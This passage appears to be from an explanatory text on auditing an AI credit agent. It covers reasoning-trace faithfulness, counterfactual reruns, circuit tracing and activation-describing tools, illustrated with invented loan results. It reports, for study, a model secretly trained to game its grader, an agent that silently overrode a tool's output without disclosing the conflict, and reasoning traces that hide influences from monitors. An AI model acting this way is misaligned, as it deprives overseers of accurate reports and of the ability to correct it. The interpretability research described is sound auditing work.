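METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this distinction on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B. The researchers gave the models mathematics problems too hard for them, together with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others had to be worked out, for example by counting the characters in a Latin phrase and adding 4,002. The problems were not multiple-choice, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

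The models' traces often omitted the easy clues. When the models had to write out steps to solve a clue, METR found only 3 traces in 21,272 that plausibly hid both those steps and the use of the clue. Another model, which saw the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue, identified 99.3 per cent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of those that had not.

METR used a looser standard of faithfulness than the hint tests did. It counted a trace as faithful if it showed the main steps, even if it gave a false source for them, such as a dream. A false source would matter to an auditor, because a trace that calculates correctly with a debt of 4,000 euros but attributes the figure to the wrong document could send the auditor to the wrong file. The researchers also used an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, although the results held up under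 modest attempts to make the models hide their reasoning.

The two positions are mostly compatible. Barez and colleagues show that a trace can omit a cause, and METR shows that long, difficult reasoning usually leaves some sign in it. Working out whether the applicant can afford the instalments takes several steps, such as adding up three months of payments, so the raw trace is quite likely to show a mistake there. But the agent may raise the rating because of a postcode without writing down any step.

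Models can also do a growing range of tasks without a written trace. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, acknowledges that the model's traces reveal less than its predecessor's. Davies and Bearman add that OpenAI found a much larger set of tasks that Astra can complete with no trace, and that Google DeepMind considers Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though Argon's traces remain readable and informative. METR's figures for 2025 models may therefore be too favourable for these newer ones. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that extra training can make traces more useful to a reader, but its authors don't yet know how well the improvement survives further training.

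### The missed payment and the postcode

The applicant's trace cites the missed payment, her new job and her low income. The auditor may infer that the agent identified these facts before it gave the rating, and that they could have influenced it. If the missed payment was someone else's, the auditor has found a serious error and knows what to investigate next. But the trace alone doesn't show that the missed payment caused the refusal, or that it mattered more than the other two facts. The trace presents low income no differently from the others, although a good income would have lowered her mean rating only to 50, still above the limit.

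The auditor can't conclude that the applicant's postcode played no part just because the trace doesn't mention it. A model can be influenced by a postcode without writing about it, and the lender may have only a summary of the trace.

The practical check is to change the fact in the file and run the agent again. Karvonen and colleagues automated this for thousands of odd answers from language models. In one case, Gemma misstated what a short piece of code does in 26 of 30 runs. After the researchers renamed two items in the code from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30, so the names had caused the mistake. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such experiments, cost about one or two dollars. Testing a loan agent will cost more, because the agent calls the model several times per run.

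Here are invented results for the applicant. The margin of error for the difference between two refusal rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *n* runs each, is:

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

| Change to the file | Runs of each version | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment removed | 30 | 27 | 2 | 83 ± 14 |
| Different postcode | 30 | 27 | 24 | 10 ± 18 |
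| Different postcode | 400 | 360 | 320 | 10 ± 5 |

Thirty runs are plenty to confirm that the missed payment mattered, but too few to confirm that the postcode did, because a fall of 10 points could easily be chance. With 400 runs, the auditor can be fairly confident that the postcode raised the risk of refusal, even though it never appeared in the trace.

The agent has to start over in every run and write a new trace. If the auditor left the old trace in the input, the input would still contain "payment missed in January", and the model might rate the applicant on its old notes instead of the corrected file.

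If removing a cited fact had changed nothing, that fact might have been irrelevant, or the remaining facts might have been enough for a refusal by themselves. The eight versions of her file would help the auditor tell these cases apart. Uncited facts are harder to check, because the auditor can't tell from the trace which ones to test. The auditor tried the postcode because lenders have misused it in the past, but a less familiar influence, such as the employer's letterhead, could go unnoticed however many times the auditor reran the model.

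## What can an auditor learn from inside the model?

The model's activations might reveal influences that the auditor never thought to test. If the lender runs a model with public weights on its own computers, the auditor can rerun it on the file of the refused applicant who missed a payment, record the activations, and try to work out what led the model to write "60".

The main method for doing this comes from two papers by researchers at Anthropic. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, set out the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. It has four steps:

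1. Run the model on the text and record its activations.
2. Use a trained dictionary to break the activations into internal features, which are patterns that people can often link to a concept.
3. Trace which features influenced the output, and draw the result as an attribution graph.
4. Suppress or amplify some of these features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

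### Breaking activations into features

Recording the activations is easy, but nobody can read them directly, probably because the patterns for different concepts overlap. Researchers separate the patterns with a dictionary, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. One common kind, the sparse autoencoder, turns each vector of activations into a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the vector from the list. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

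(size of the rebuilding error)² + *λ* × (penalty for active features)

The number *λ* sets how much the penalty counts.

The toy model with two neurons and three concepts shows why the penalty is useful. For a file with a temporary contract and a missed payment, its activations were 0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary that has learned the three patterns can rebuild these activations with strengths of 1 for the contract, 1 for the payment and 0 for a change of address. Strengths of 2, 2 and 1 give the same activations, because equal amounts of all three patterns cancel out. The penalty favours the first set, which is correct. But if a file contains all three facts, their patterns cancel out completely and the dictionary finds nothing.

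The features have no names after training, so a person or another model names each one by reading the texts in which it is most active and looking for what they have in common. Šekrst and Geld (2026) repeat an old warning about this step in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They caution that a name can predict when a feature is active and still describe something that only occurs alongside its real trigger. A feature named "temporary contract" might respond to employment agencies, and an auditor who trusted the name would blame the decision on the wrong fact.

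Ameisen and colleagues use a related kind of dictionary called a transcoder, which learns to use its own features to reproduce the output of the small network in each layer. This makes it possible to trace how one feature affects another. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

### Tracing what led to the output

Researchers substitute the transcoder for the small networks to make a replacement model, which doesn't always behave like the original. In a test that used a smaller research model and left out the easiest tokens, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's only 50 per cent of the time.

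The researchers therefore correct the replacement for each text they study. They leave the original model's attention unchanged and add an "error" term to make up the difference wherever the transcoder gets a result wrong. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that text, but may compute it differently.

Within this corrected version, the influences on a feature simply add up:

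contribution = strength of the source feature × strength of the connection

Here is an invented calculation for a feature that the auditor has named "likely to default":

| Source | Strength | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Under a year in the job | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Regular salary | 2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Error | – | – | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.5 |

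The missed payment contributes the most, and the regular salary partly offsets it. The error, which nobody can interpret, contributes a fifth of the total.

An attribution graph shows these contributions for all the active features, from the words in the file to the token "60". Even a short text can produce millions of connections, so software removes the ones that matter least. The reduced graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and errors and accounts for 20 per cent less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections, and researchers then group the items by hand.

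### Testing the graph on the original model

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Lindsey and colleagues tested one such hypothesis with the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "Austin". In the graph, the word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". They suppressed the Texas features in the original model and switched on features for California, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

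This is good evidence that the model worked out the state as a step toward naming the capital. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut at the same time.

A medical example is closer to the lender's problem. The researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in her upper abdomen, and asked the model which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The description never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the graph contained features for it, and her pregnancy and blood pressure contributed most to them. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the other diagnosis in the graph, a gallbladder problem.

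If the method worked as well on the loan file, the auditor might find a conclusion that is in neither the file nor the trace, such as "about to lose her job". But Lindsey and colleagues chose a textbook case with a clear diagnosis, and they caution against trusting a model's medical answers on this evidence.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59. It answered 95, and when they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

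The graph shows a different method, with two main parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer as roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits and in effect applies a memorised rule that a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model answered 98, which fits the graph if the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. The model answered 91 instead, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The tests still support the idea that the model uses two separate paths, because suppressing the last digits left its estimate of the answer's size mostly intact.

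Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe the school method, while training shaped its own way of adding without anyone describing it. An auditor could easily have accepted the explanation, since the method is sensible and the answer is right. Similarly, even if the loan agent's explanation is that it subtracted the applicant's rent from her salary, it may have made a rough estimate instead, which could be wrong for an applicant close to the limit.

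### A satisfying account for one prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, and even in those the method captured only a small part of what the model did.

The transcoder does not reproduce everything, and the largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 21.7 per cent. Errors can make up most of the graph when the text is unusual. For example, when the researchers gave the model a request for malicious software in garbled spelling, the graph for the garbled words was almost entirely error, and they could not trace why the model refused.

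The original graphs also leave out how attention works. When the researchers asked the model in which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it chose B. The graph showed little more than that the "B" in the answer came from the "B" in the question, so it didn't explain how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph for the loan might similarly connect the rating to the payment missed in January without showing why the model gave that payment more attention than the payments made on time.

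A graph normally shows only active features, but inactive ones can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and a familiar name switches them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, researchers have to look at features that were inactive. In the loan case, a letter from a well-known employer might switch off a feature for "unverified income", and an auditor who looked only at active features would miss that effect.

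The work is also slow. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a graph, and testing it can take longer. Anthropic estimated that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort. The loan file has 3,000 tokens, and each graph explains only one token of the output. If the agent wrote 300 tokens of notes before the rating, understanding the graphs for all of them would take 300 to 600 hours. In practice the auditor would have to choose a few tokens, such as "60" and the word "high" in "high risk".

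All this makes a negative result weak evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their method would only slightly reduce the likelihood that there was one. An auditor therefore could not conclude that the lender didn't use the applicant's postcode just because the graph has no trace of it.

### Newer tools

The method has since become easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) released software that draws attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. In July 2025, researchers published an extension on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's website for this work, that adds attention to the graphs, though they list many open questions. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced that circuit tracing with attention was available on Neuronpedia,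 a public website. The lender's auditor could therefore try the method without building the software.

A bigger change came in May 2026, when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented a way to put activations into words. They start with two copies of the model. The first reads a single vector of activations and writes a short description of it. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second. The score is:

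1 − (error of the rebuilt vectors ÷ error from always guessing the average vector)

If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the second copy reduces it to 3, the score is 0.7. The three Claude models in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why did the agent ignore its tool?

One of their cases is close to what the lender's auditor needs, because it explains a single action by an agent. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers noticed that it sometimes ignored a tool's output. In one test, they gave it an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and told it to use a code-running tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict.

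The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and had then used its own answer instead of the tool's. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

An attribution graph used to check the main finding showed that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model read the problem, and that they outweighed a feature for the tool's 492. If the loan agent had a letter confirming a permanent contract but still treated the contract as temporary, an auditor could similarly ask what outweighed the letter. However, the test was easier to interpret than a disputed loan would be, because it had a known right answer and a planted fault.

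In another case, an early version of the same model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and before anything in the message clearly suggested it. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They could fix the cause because they had the training data, which a lender's auditor would not have.

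Descriptions of a model's activations may help auditors even without access to its training data. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit known flaws in how another model graded its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. With the descriptions, the agents could find the underlying cause of this behavior without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The choice of layer also mattered, since descriptions of activations from a later layer did not mention the grading flaws as such.

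### Can auditors believe the descriptions?

The descriptions often contain false details. For example, one for a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specifics, and that claims repeated across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings with another method.

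If a description of the model's activations on the loan file mentioned a divorce, the auditor could look for one in the file. The auditor has no comparable way to check a claim that the model considered the applicant dishonest.

Šekrst and Geld argue that the training itself is the problem. If the second copy can rebuild the activations, the description contains enough information to identify them, but it may still be false. A passport number likewise identifies a person without describing their character.

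Fraser-Taliente and colleagues agree that their training does not require descriptions to be truthful or even readable, but they offer experimental evidence that the descriptions can be accurate. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions mentioned a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They take this as evidence that the descriptions had captured what the model believed about the reward.

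Šekrst and Geld accept that the activations influenced the choice, but not that they must be a belief, because the edit might have worked like a new instruction. This seems right, but an auditor doesn't need to settle whether the activations are a belief. For the loan, it would be enough to know that some pattern linked to dishonesty had raised the rating. The descriptions are a fast way to find such a pattern, and a test on the original model can then show whether it affected the rating.

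Computation is another limit. Each vector takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 3,000-token loan file would take 1.5 million. The published tools were also built for the original model, and the lender may have trained its copy further. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that an auditor is more likely to receive such a copy, and that training a new tool for each one would cost more than the audit. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that existing tools still worked on lightly adapted copies, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains one model to describe the activations of several others, including models from different families.

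### Would a second auditor find the same circuit?

A provider might support its technical documentation under the EU AI Act with a circuit, the set of components and connections said to produce a behaviour. Such evidence is of little use if another competent analyst would find a different circuit in the same model. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often that happens.

The study used GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, and one much-studied task. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Software for finding circuits scores each of the model's 32,491 connections by its effect on the answer and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The analyst has to make several choices along the way:

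- how to score the connections
- what to put in place of a connection's signal when testing it
- which altered sentences supply the replacement signal
- how to measure whether the circuit still does the task, and how well it must do
- which wording and which sample of sentences to use

Mahale took every option from published software and fixed the analysis plan in advance. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of settings. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required standard and 8,279 did not. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of short statement a provider might file, about whether the behaviour was mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether few or many components took part.

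The statements differed in 73.2 per cent of pairs of settings. According to the most common statement, which covered 41.1 per cent of the settings, the behaviour was in the early layers and spread over many components. According to the second most common, which covered 28.5 per cent, it was in the late layers, in a few components. A regulator who received both would have contradictory accounts of the same behaviour.

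### Working out the flip rate

Mahale calls the share of pairs that differ the flip rate. Suppose five analysts study one model, and three of them report "early layers" while two report "late layers". There are ten pairs of analysts. In 3 × 2 = 6 of them, one analyst says early and the other late, so the flip rate is 60 per cent. The general formula gives the same result:

flip rate = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ [*N*(*N* − 1)] = 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (5 × 4) = 0.6

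*N* is the number of analysts and *n* is the number who gave a particular statement. With nine possible statements, as in the study, the rate can hardly exceed 89 per cent, however much the analysts disagree.

The study also proposes a rule for when a provider may file such a statement. The provider lists all the settings that a competent analyst could defend, runs them, and files the statement only if a large enough share of the results agrees with it:

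share of the commonest statement ≥ 1 − tolerance

With a tolerance of 20 per cent, four of the five analysts would have to agree, so "early layers" fails with three. The GPT-2 result also fails, since 41.1 per cent is below the required 80. Even the simplest statement for people affected by a decision, which has only two possible versions, fails at 72.9 per cent. The rule is practical for a regulator because it doesn't require deciding which settings are correct. But a provider could pass by leaving inconvenient settings off the list, so someone independent would have to check the list.

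### How serious is the disagreement?

Regulators probably could not solve the problem by prescribing one of the settings. Fixing the most influential one, how to measure whether a circuit does the task, lowered the flip rate only to 59.4 per cent.

Half of all pairs of circuits shared no more than about 4 per cent of their connections. Circuits with different connections could still do the same thing, so Mahale checked whether they got the same sentences right. They agreed on 60 per cent of sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given how often each circuit was right. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they scored 0.015.

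Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the circuits, which varied from 10 connections to 10,000. Among circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits of the same size. The method does find something real about the model. But the 27 per cent is an average over very different sizes:

| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, circuits found | Flip rate, random circuits |
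|---|---|---|
| 20 | 34% | 66% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The largest circuits always agree because they include so many components that only one statement is possible. We learn little about the model from this agreement, and it lowers the average flip rate. At every size up to 2,000 connections, the flip rate was between 34 and 58 per cent. Random circuits did better from 500 to 2,000 connections because they also spread over so much of the model that they nearly always produced the same statement.

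The study covers one small, old model and one task. Larger models remain untested, and Mahale doesn't predict whether they would do better or worse. A repeat on a second small model, Pythia-160m, was planned when the study came out.

It also counts every combination of settings equally. Two real auditors would probably both start with the usual settings, so they might disagree less than 73 per cent of the time. The circuits describe how the model handles a whole type of sentence, while an attribution graph explains one output, so the figures do not measure the reliability of Anthropic's graphs. Even so, they are a good reason for an auditor to ask for a second analysis with different settings before relying on any circuit.

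### More than one circuit can fit

Better software might not remove the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues (2025) found that a behaviour can have more than one explanation by the field's own standards. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, writing that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well.

In an invented example, a model refuses anyone with a missed payment through one path and anyone with a new job through another. It refuses an applicant who has both. One analyst keeps only the first path, and the reduced model still refuses her. Another keeps only the second and gets the same result. Each has found a small circuit that reproduces the decision, but neither circuit fully explains it. The analysts could tell the circuits apart by testing applicants with only a missed payment or only a new job,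 but a real model may have many such paths, and nobody can test every possible file.

Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared rules for checking this kind of research. They start from the dispute over networks trained on group theory, in which both conflicting papers had passed peer review. They propose a public platform where researchers post failed replications, criticisms and small results that don't fit into papers. Experts would turn what they learn there into guidelines, and software would track which experiments each claim depends on.

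The proposal is mostly a plan, but some of its first guidelines would already help the lender's auditor to question a specialist's report:

- Did the specialist test the explanation on files other than the ones that suggested it?
- Does the report include cases where the method failed?
- Does the method give a different result on a scrambled or random model, as it should?
- Did the specialist change something inside the model, or only observe that a feature and a refusal occur together?

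The paper warns against treating such a list as proof of quality, because a study can pass every check and still be wrong.

### Confirming a narrow claim

An auditor rarely needs the full explanation. In the Dallas example, other circuits might explain "Austin" equally well, and the direct shortcut played some part. But when the researchers replaced the internal representation of Texas with that of California, the original model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that a step for the state influenced the answer, whichever full circuit is correct.

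The postcode is a good candidate for such a test. By changing it in the file, the auditor found that refusals fell from 360 to 320 in 400 runs. This shows that the postcode mattered, but not what it stood for. Suppose a graph then points to a feature that the auditor has named "poor neighbourhood". The auditor leaves the original postcode in the file, suppresses that feature, and runs the agent again. As a control, the auditor also suppresses an unrelated feature by a similar amount. These results are invented:

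| Version | Refusals in 400 runs |
|---|---|
| Original file | 360 |
| Different postcode | 320 |
| Original postcode, "poor neighbourhood" suppressed | 322 |
| Original postcode, unrelated feature suppressed | 358 |

Suppressing the feature lowers the refusal rate by 9.5 percentage points, give or take 5, which is about as much as changing the postcode does. Suppressing the unrelated feature makes almost no difference. The auditor can reasonably report that this feature raised the applicant's risk of refusal, and that most of the postcode's effect probably passed through it. A second auditor could repeat the test without having to agree with the first on a circuit for the whole decision.

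The result depends on how strongly the auditor suppresses the feature. Strong suppression can push the model into a state that no real file would produce, so the auditor should try several strengths. The auditor should also test whether the name "poor neighbourhood" is accurate. If the feature is just as active for wealthy areas with many immigrants, the lender has a different and probably more serious problem.

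## How does explaining to a regulator differ from understanding the model?

An auditor who reports that a feature named "poor neighbourhood" raised an applicant's risk of refusal has described a small part of the model's mechanism. Few regulators would ask for this. They want to know why the lender refused her, whether it was allowed to, and how it knows that its answer is right. Explaining the decision to them and understanding the model differ on five points:

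| | Explanation for a regulator | Understanding of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The lender's decision, including the documents, the instructions and the limit of 45 | The computation that turned the loan file into "60" |
| Audience | Supervisors, courts and applicants, few of whom know much about neural networks | Researchers and specialist auditors |
| Detail | A few facts and the rule that the lender applied to them | Features and connections, often thousands for a single token |
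| What makes it true | The facts are correct and made the difference that the lender claims | The named components produce the output in the original model |
| How to check it | Compare the documents with the originals, change the facts and rerun the agent | Change components inside the model and see whether the output changes as predicted |

For a regulator, the claim that a missed payment led to the refusal is true if the agent would have approved the loan without the missed payment, whatever happened inside the model. A researcher who wants the mechanism would start from that result and ask how the missed payment led to the refusal.

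### Reasons without a mechanism, and the reverse

The lender can give the applicant good reasons without knowing how the model works internally. When the auditor reran her application without the missed payment, the system nearly always approved it. The reruns also showed that a longer time in her job would have brought her mean rating under the limit. The lender could write to her: "We refused your application mainly because you missed a payment in January and have been in your job for less than a year. With a clean payment record, our system would very probably have approved it."

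This letter gives specific reasons that American lenders could use. It also contains the kind of counterfactual that the Court of Justice suggested might be enough in Europe. The lender can show its supervisor the decision record and the test results without anyone having to examine the model's internals.

Suppose the lender instead sends her a complete, accurate record of the computation, with every weight, activation and operation in order. Nobody could work through its roughly 420 trillion operations. The record would prove that the computer did the arithmetic correctly, which nobody had disputed, but she could not find her missed payment in it, and an examiner could not tell from it whether her postcode had affected the decision.

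Better tools could reduce this record to something a specialist can read, but they would not answer all of the auditor's questions. Even a researcher who knew exactly how the missed payment raised the rating would not know whether the payment was the applicant's or whether 45 is a reasonable limit. Those answers are in the bank's records and the lender's credit policy.

### Is a reason found afterwards a real reason?

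Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that the usual explanations of opaque models are "insincere-by-design". They mainly criticize LIME and SHAP, which they say explain a simple approximation of the model and present that explanation as the reasons for the decision.

They compare this to a court clerk explaining a judge's decision. A prisoner who was refused parole one morning asks the clerk why. The clerk sees that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a school diploma in prison, and tells the prisoner that the missing diploma was the reason, without knowing whether the judge cared about diplomas. If everyone released that morning had worn a blue T-shirt, an explanation based on the T-shirt would have fitted the cases equally well. People would reject that explanation because they know something about judges, but software that only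 looks for a good fit has no such knowledge.

A bad approximation can also mislead people about what to do next. In another invented example, a law school uses a neural network to admit students based on their earlier grades and entrance test scores. A simple approximation of the network works well for average applicants. But for an applicant with a very high test score of 175, it gives a required grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires about 3.4. A rejected applicant who relied on this explanation could be rejected again.

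The criticism is fair when a firm passes off an approximation as its reasons, but it applies less to the lender's letter. The auditor can make the loan agent decide the same case again with one fact changed, while the clerk can't make the judge do so with a diploma in the file. Babic and Cohen themselves say that an algorithm's counterpart to a sincere reason is one that causally connects its inputs to its prediction. Rerunning the file without the missed payment gives direct evidence of such a connection.

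That evidence covers only this file, and the lender should say so. In one of their examples, someone tells a man they don't date men under six feet, and a month later he finds them dating a shorter man. The lender would mislead the applicant in the same way if its letter implied that everyone with a clean payment record gets a loan.

### Should the lender justify the refusal instead?

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, also thinks technical explanations fail consumers, but he wants lenders to give consumers a legal justification. He starts from a distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery and the context of justification, which closely matches Tajouri and colleagues' distinction between explanation and justification. Like Doshi-Velez and colleagues, he notes that nobody expects a human decision-maker to report which neurons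 fired, and he thinks much technical work on explanation offers consumers the equivalent of such a report.

In his account, a justification sets out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connects them in a logical argument. It can't just cite the model. He compares the lender to a Polish court that consults an expert witness. The court may nearly always follow the expert, but it has to do more in its judgment than note that an expert has decided.

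For the loan, the lender could start with the EU's Consumer Credit Directive, which requires it to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. It could then show that a missed payment is relevant because customers who missed payments have defaulted more often in the past, and that the information is accurate because the bank has confirmed the January payment was late. The applicant can dispute each step.

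But Tajouri and colleagues' warning that a justification can hide the real reason also applies here. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank may justify a refusal with any legitimate reason that fits the data, even if that reason did not lead to the refusal. Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants harsher sentences and says each time that the defendant showed no remorse. Each judgment looks acceptable by itself, and the discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares cases and finds that the judge never uses this reason against white defendants.

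They accept that courts tolerate some of this, because people often don't know their own motives and the law can't demand the impossible. They think firms have less of an excuse, since a firm can choose a model people can interpret. Even a lender with an opaque model has less of an excuse, because it can test which facts changed the decision.

Górski warns that seemingly neutral data can stand in for race or gender without anyone noticing. A lender that wrote its justification from the loan file alone would miss this, so his standard works only if someone also tests the model. He suggests that language models could help write the justifications, but acknowledges they can present false information as fact.

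### Can the lender defend the rule?

The true reason for a decision may still be a bad one. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) distinguish two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if people can't follow its rules, and nonintuitive if they can follow the rules but can't see why those rules should hold. Explaining the rules solves only the first problem.

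A model that predicted complications in patients with pneumonia had learned that those with asthma were less likely to die, which would seem absurd to a doctor. The pattern in the data was real, because people with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital earlier and got faster treatment. But a hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have put these patients in danger.

The doctors could spot this error because they knew how asthma affects the lungs. If the model had linked skin cancer to a lower risk, they would have had no obvious way to tell whether the pattern made sense. Employers face the same difficulty with a real finding that workers who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An explanation could show that a hiring model used applicants' choice of browser, but the employer would still have to decide whether the model should use it.

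Selbst and Barocas therefore want firms to document how they developed a model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under. The lender can do this for its own choices, such as the limit of 45 and the instructions to the agent. Patterns that the model learned in training are harder to document because nobody at the lender chose them. For example, a missed payment adds 20 points for someone settled in their job and 35 for someone new to it. The lender can still check this pattern against its past loans. If borrowers new to their jobs who miss a payment default much more often, the lender can defend the pattern even though nobody can say how the model learned it.

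A lender should first test which facts led to the refusal and then justify its use of those facts. If it starts with the justification, it will tend to pick the facts that are easiest to defend.

### What legal experts made of four explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which legal experts judged explanations of a refused loan. The researchers contacted about thirty specialists in European data protection law and automated decisions. Nine completed a questionnaire, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews of about half an hour each.

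The experts played the part of a bank's in-house legal consultant. The bank's model gave each customer a risk score and refused anyone who scored 0.5 or more. It was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it was right about 81.5 per cent of the time. The researchers used four kinds of explanation:

- a SHAP chart of how much each fact mattered across all customers (global SHAP)
- a SHAP chart for the one customer (local SHAP)
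- a table of altered applications that the model would have approved, from a method called DICE
- a rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval, from a method called LORE

Every expert saw the global chart and two of the other three, for one customer the model had correctly rated high-risk and another it had rated wrongly.

The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete, and thought they did little to help a customer check whether a decision was lawful, or contest it. The global chart did worst, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority thought the altered applications would help a customer contest the refusal, but most did not think they would help anyone check whether it was lawful and fair. One expert said they might please a customer who wanted to reapply, but saw no way to use them to assess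 the risk of discrimination. This doubt matters given the Court of Justice's suggestion.

The experts wanted plain text alongside the charts, and several favoured combining general information with details of the individual case. Two argued strongly for adding a justification, and another observed that such explanations mostly lack the arguments a person would want to make. The experts' answers did not differ noticeably between cases where the model had been right about the customer and cases where it had been wrong.

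Nine people are too few to support percentages, and only four of them saw the rules from LORE. The bank was imaginary, and the researchers assumed that its explanations were honest and true to the model. The study is useful evidence of what lawyers can do with an explanation, but it did not test whether they would notice a false one. These experts would probably have preferred the lender's letter to a chart, but the letter would have read just as well if the missed payment had played no part in the refusal.

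### When does the mechanism matter to a regulator?

For most refusals, a regulator can do without the mechanism. There are three situations in which it may matter.

**A postcode may stand in for ethnicity.** The applicant's postcode raised her risk of refusal by about 10 percentage points, and the auditor needs to know why. One possible reason is that people in her area earn less, and another is that many of them are immigrants. The auditor can test this without opening the model by trying four kinds of postcode, with these invented results:

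| Postcode in the file | Refusals in 400 runs |
|---|---|
| Poor area, many immigrants (her own) | 360 |
| Poor area, few immigrants | 324 |
| Wealthy area, many immigrants | 356 |
| Wealthy area, few immigrants | 320 |

Moving her to a wealthy area with as many immigrants lowers the refusal rate by 1 point, which could easily be chance. Moving her to an equally poor area with few immigrants lowers it by 9 points, give or take 5. "Poor neighbourhood" was therefore probably the wrong name for the feature, and the lender has a discrimination problem.

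It is harder to test whether ethnicity affects a decision when the clues to it are spread through the file. A model might infer someone's ethnicity from a surname, the shops on a bank statement and the wording of a letter. If the auditor changes only the surname, the refusal rate may hardly change because the other clues remain. An internal feature that responds to all these clues would let the auditor suppress their effect together.

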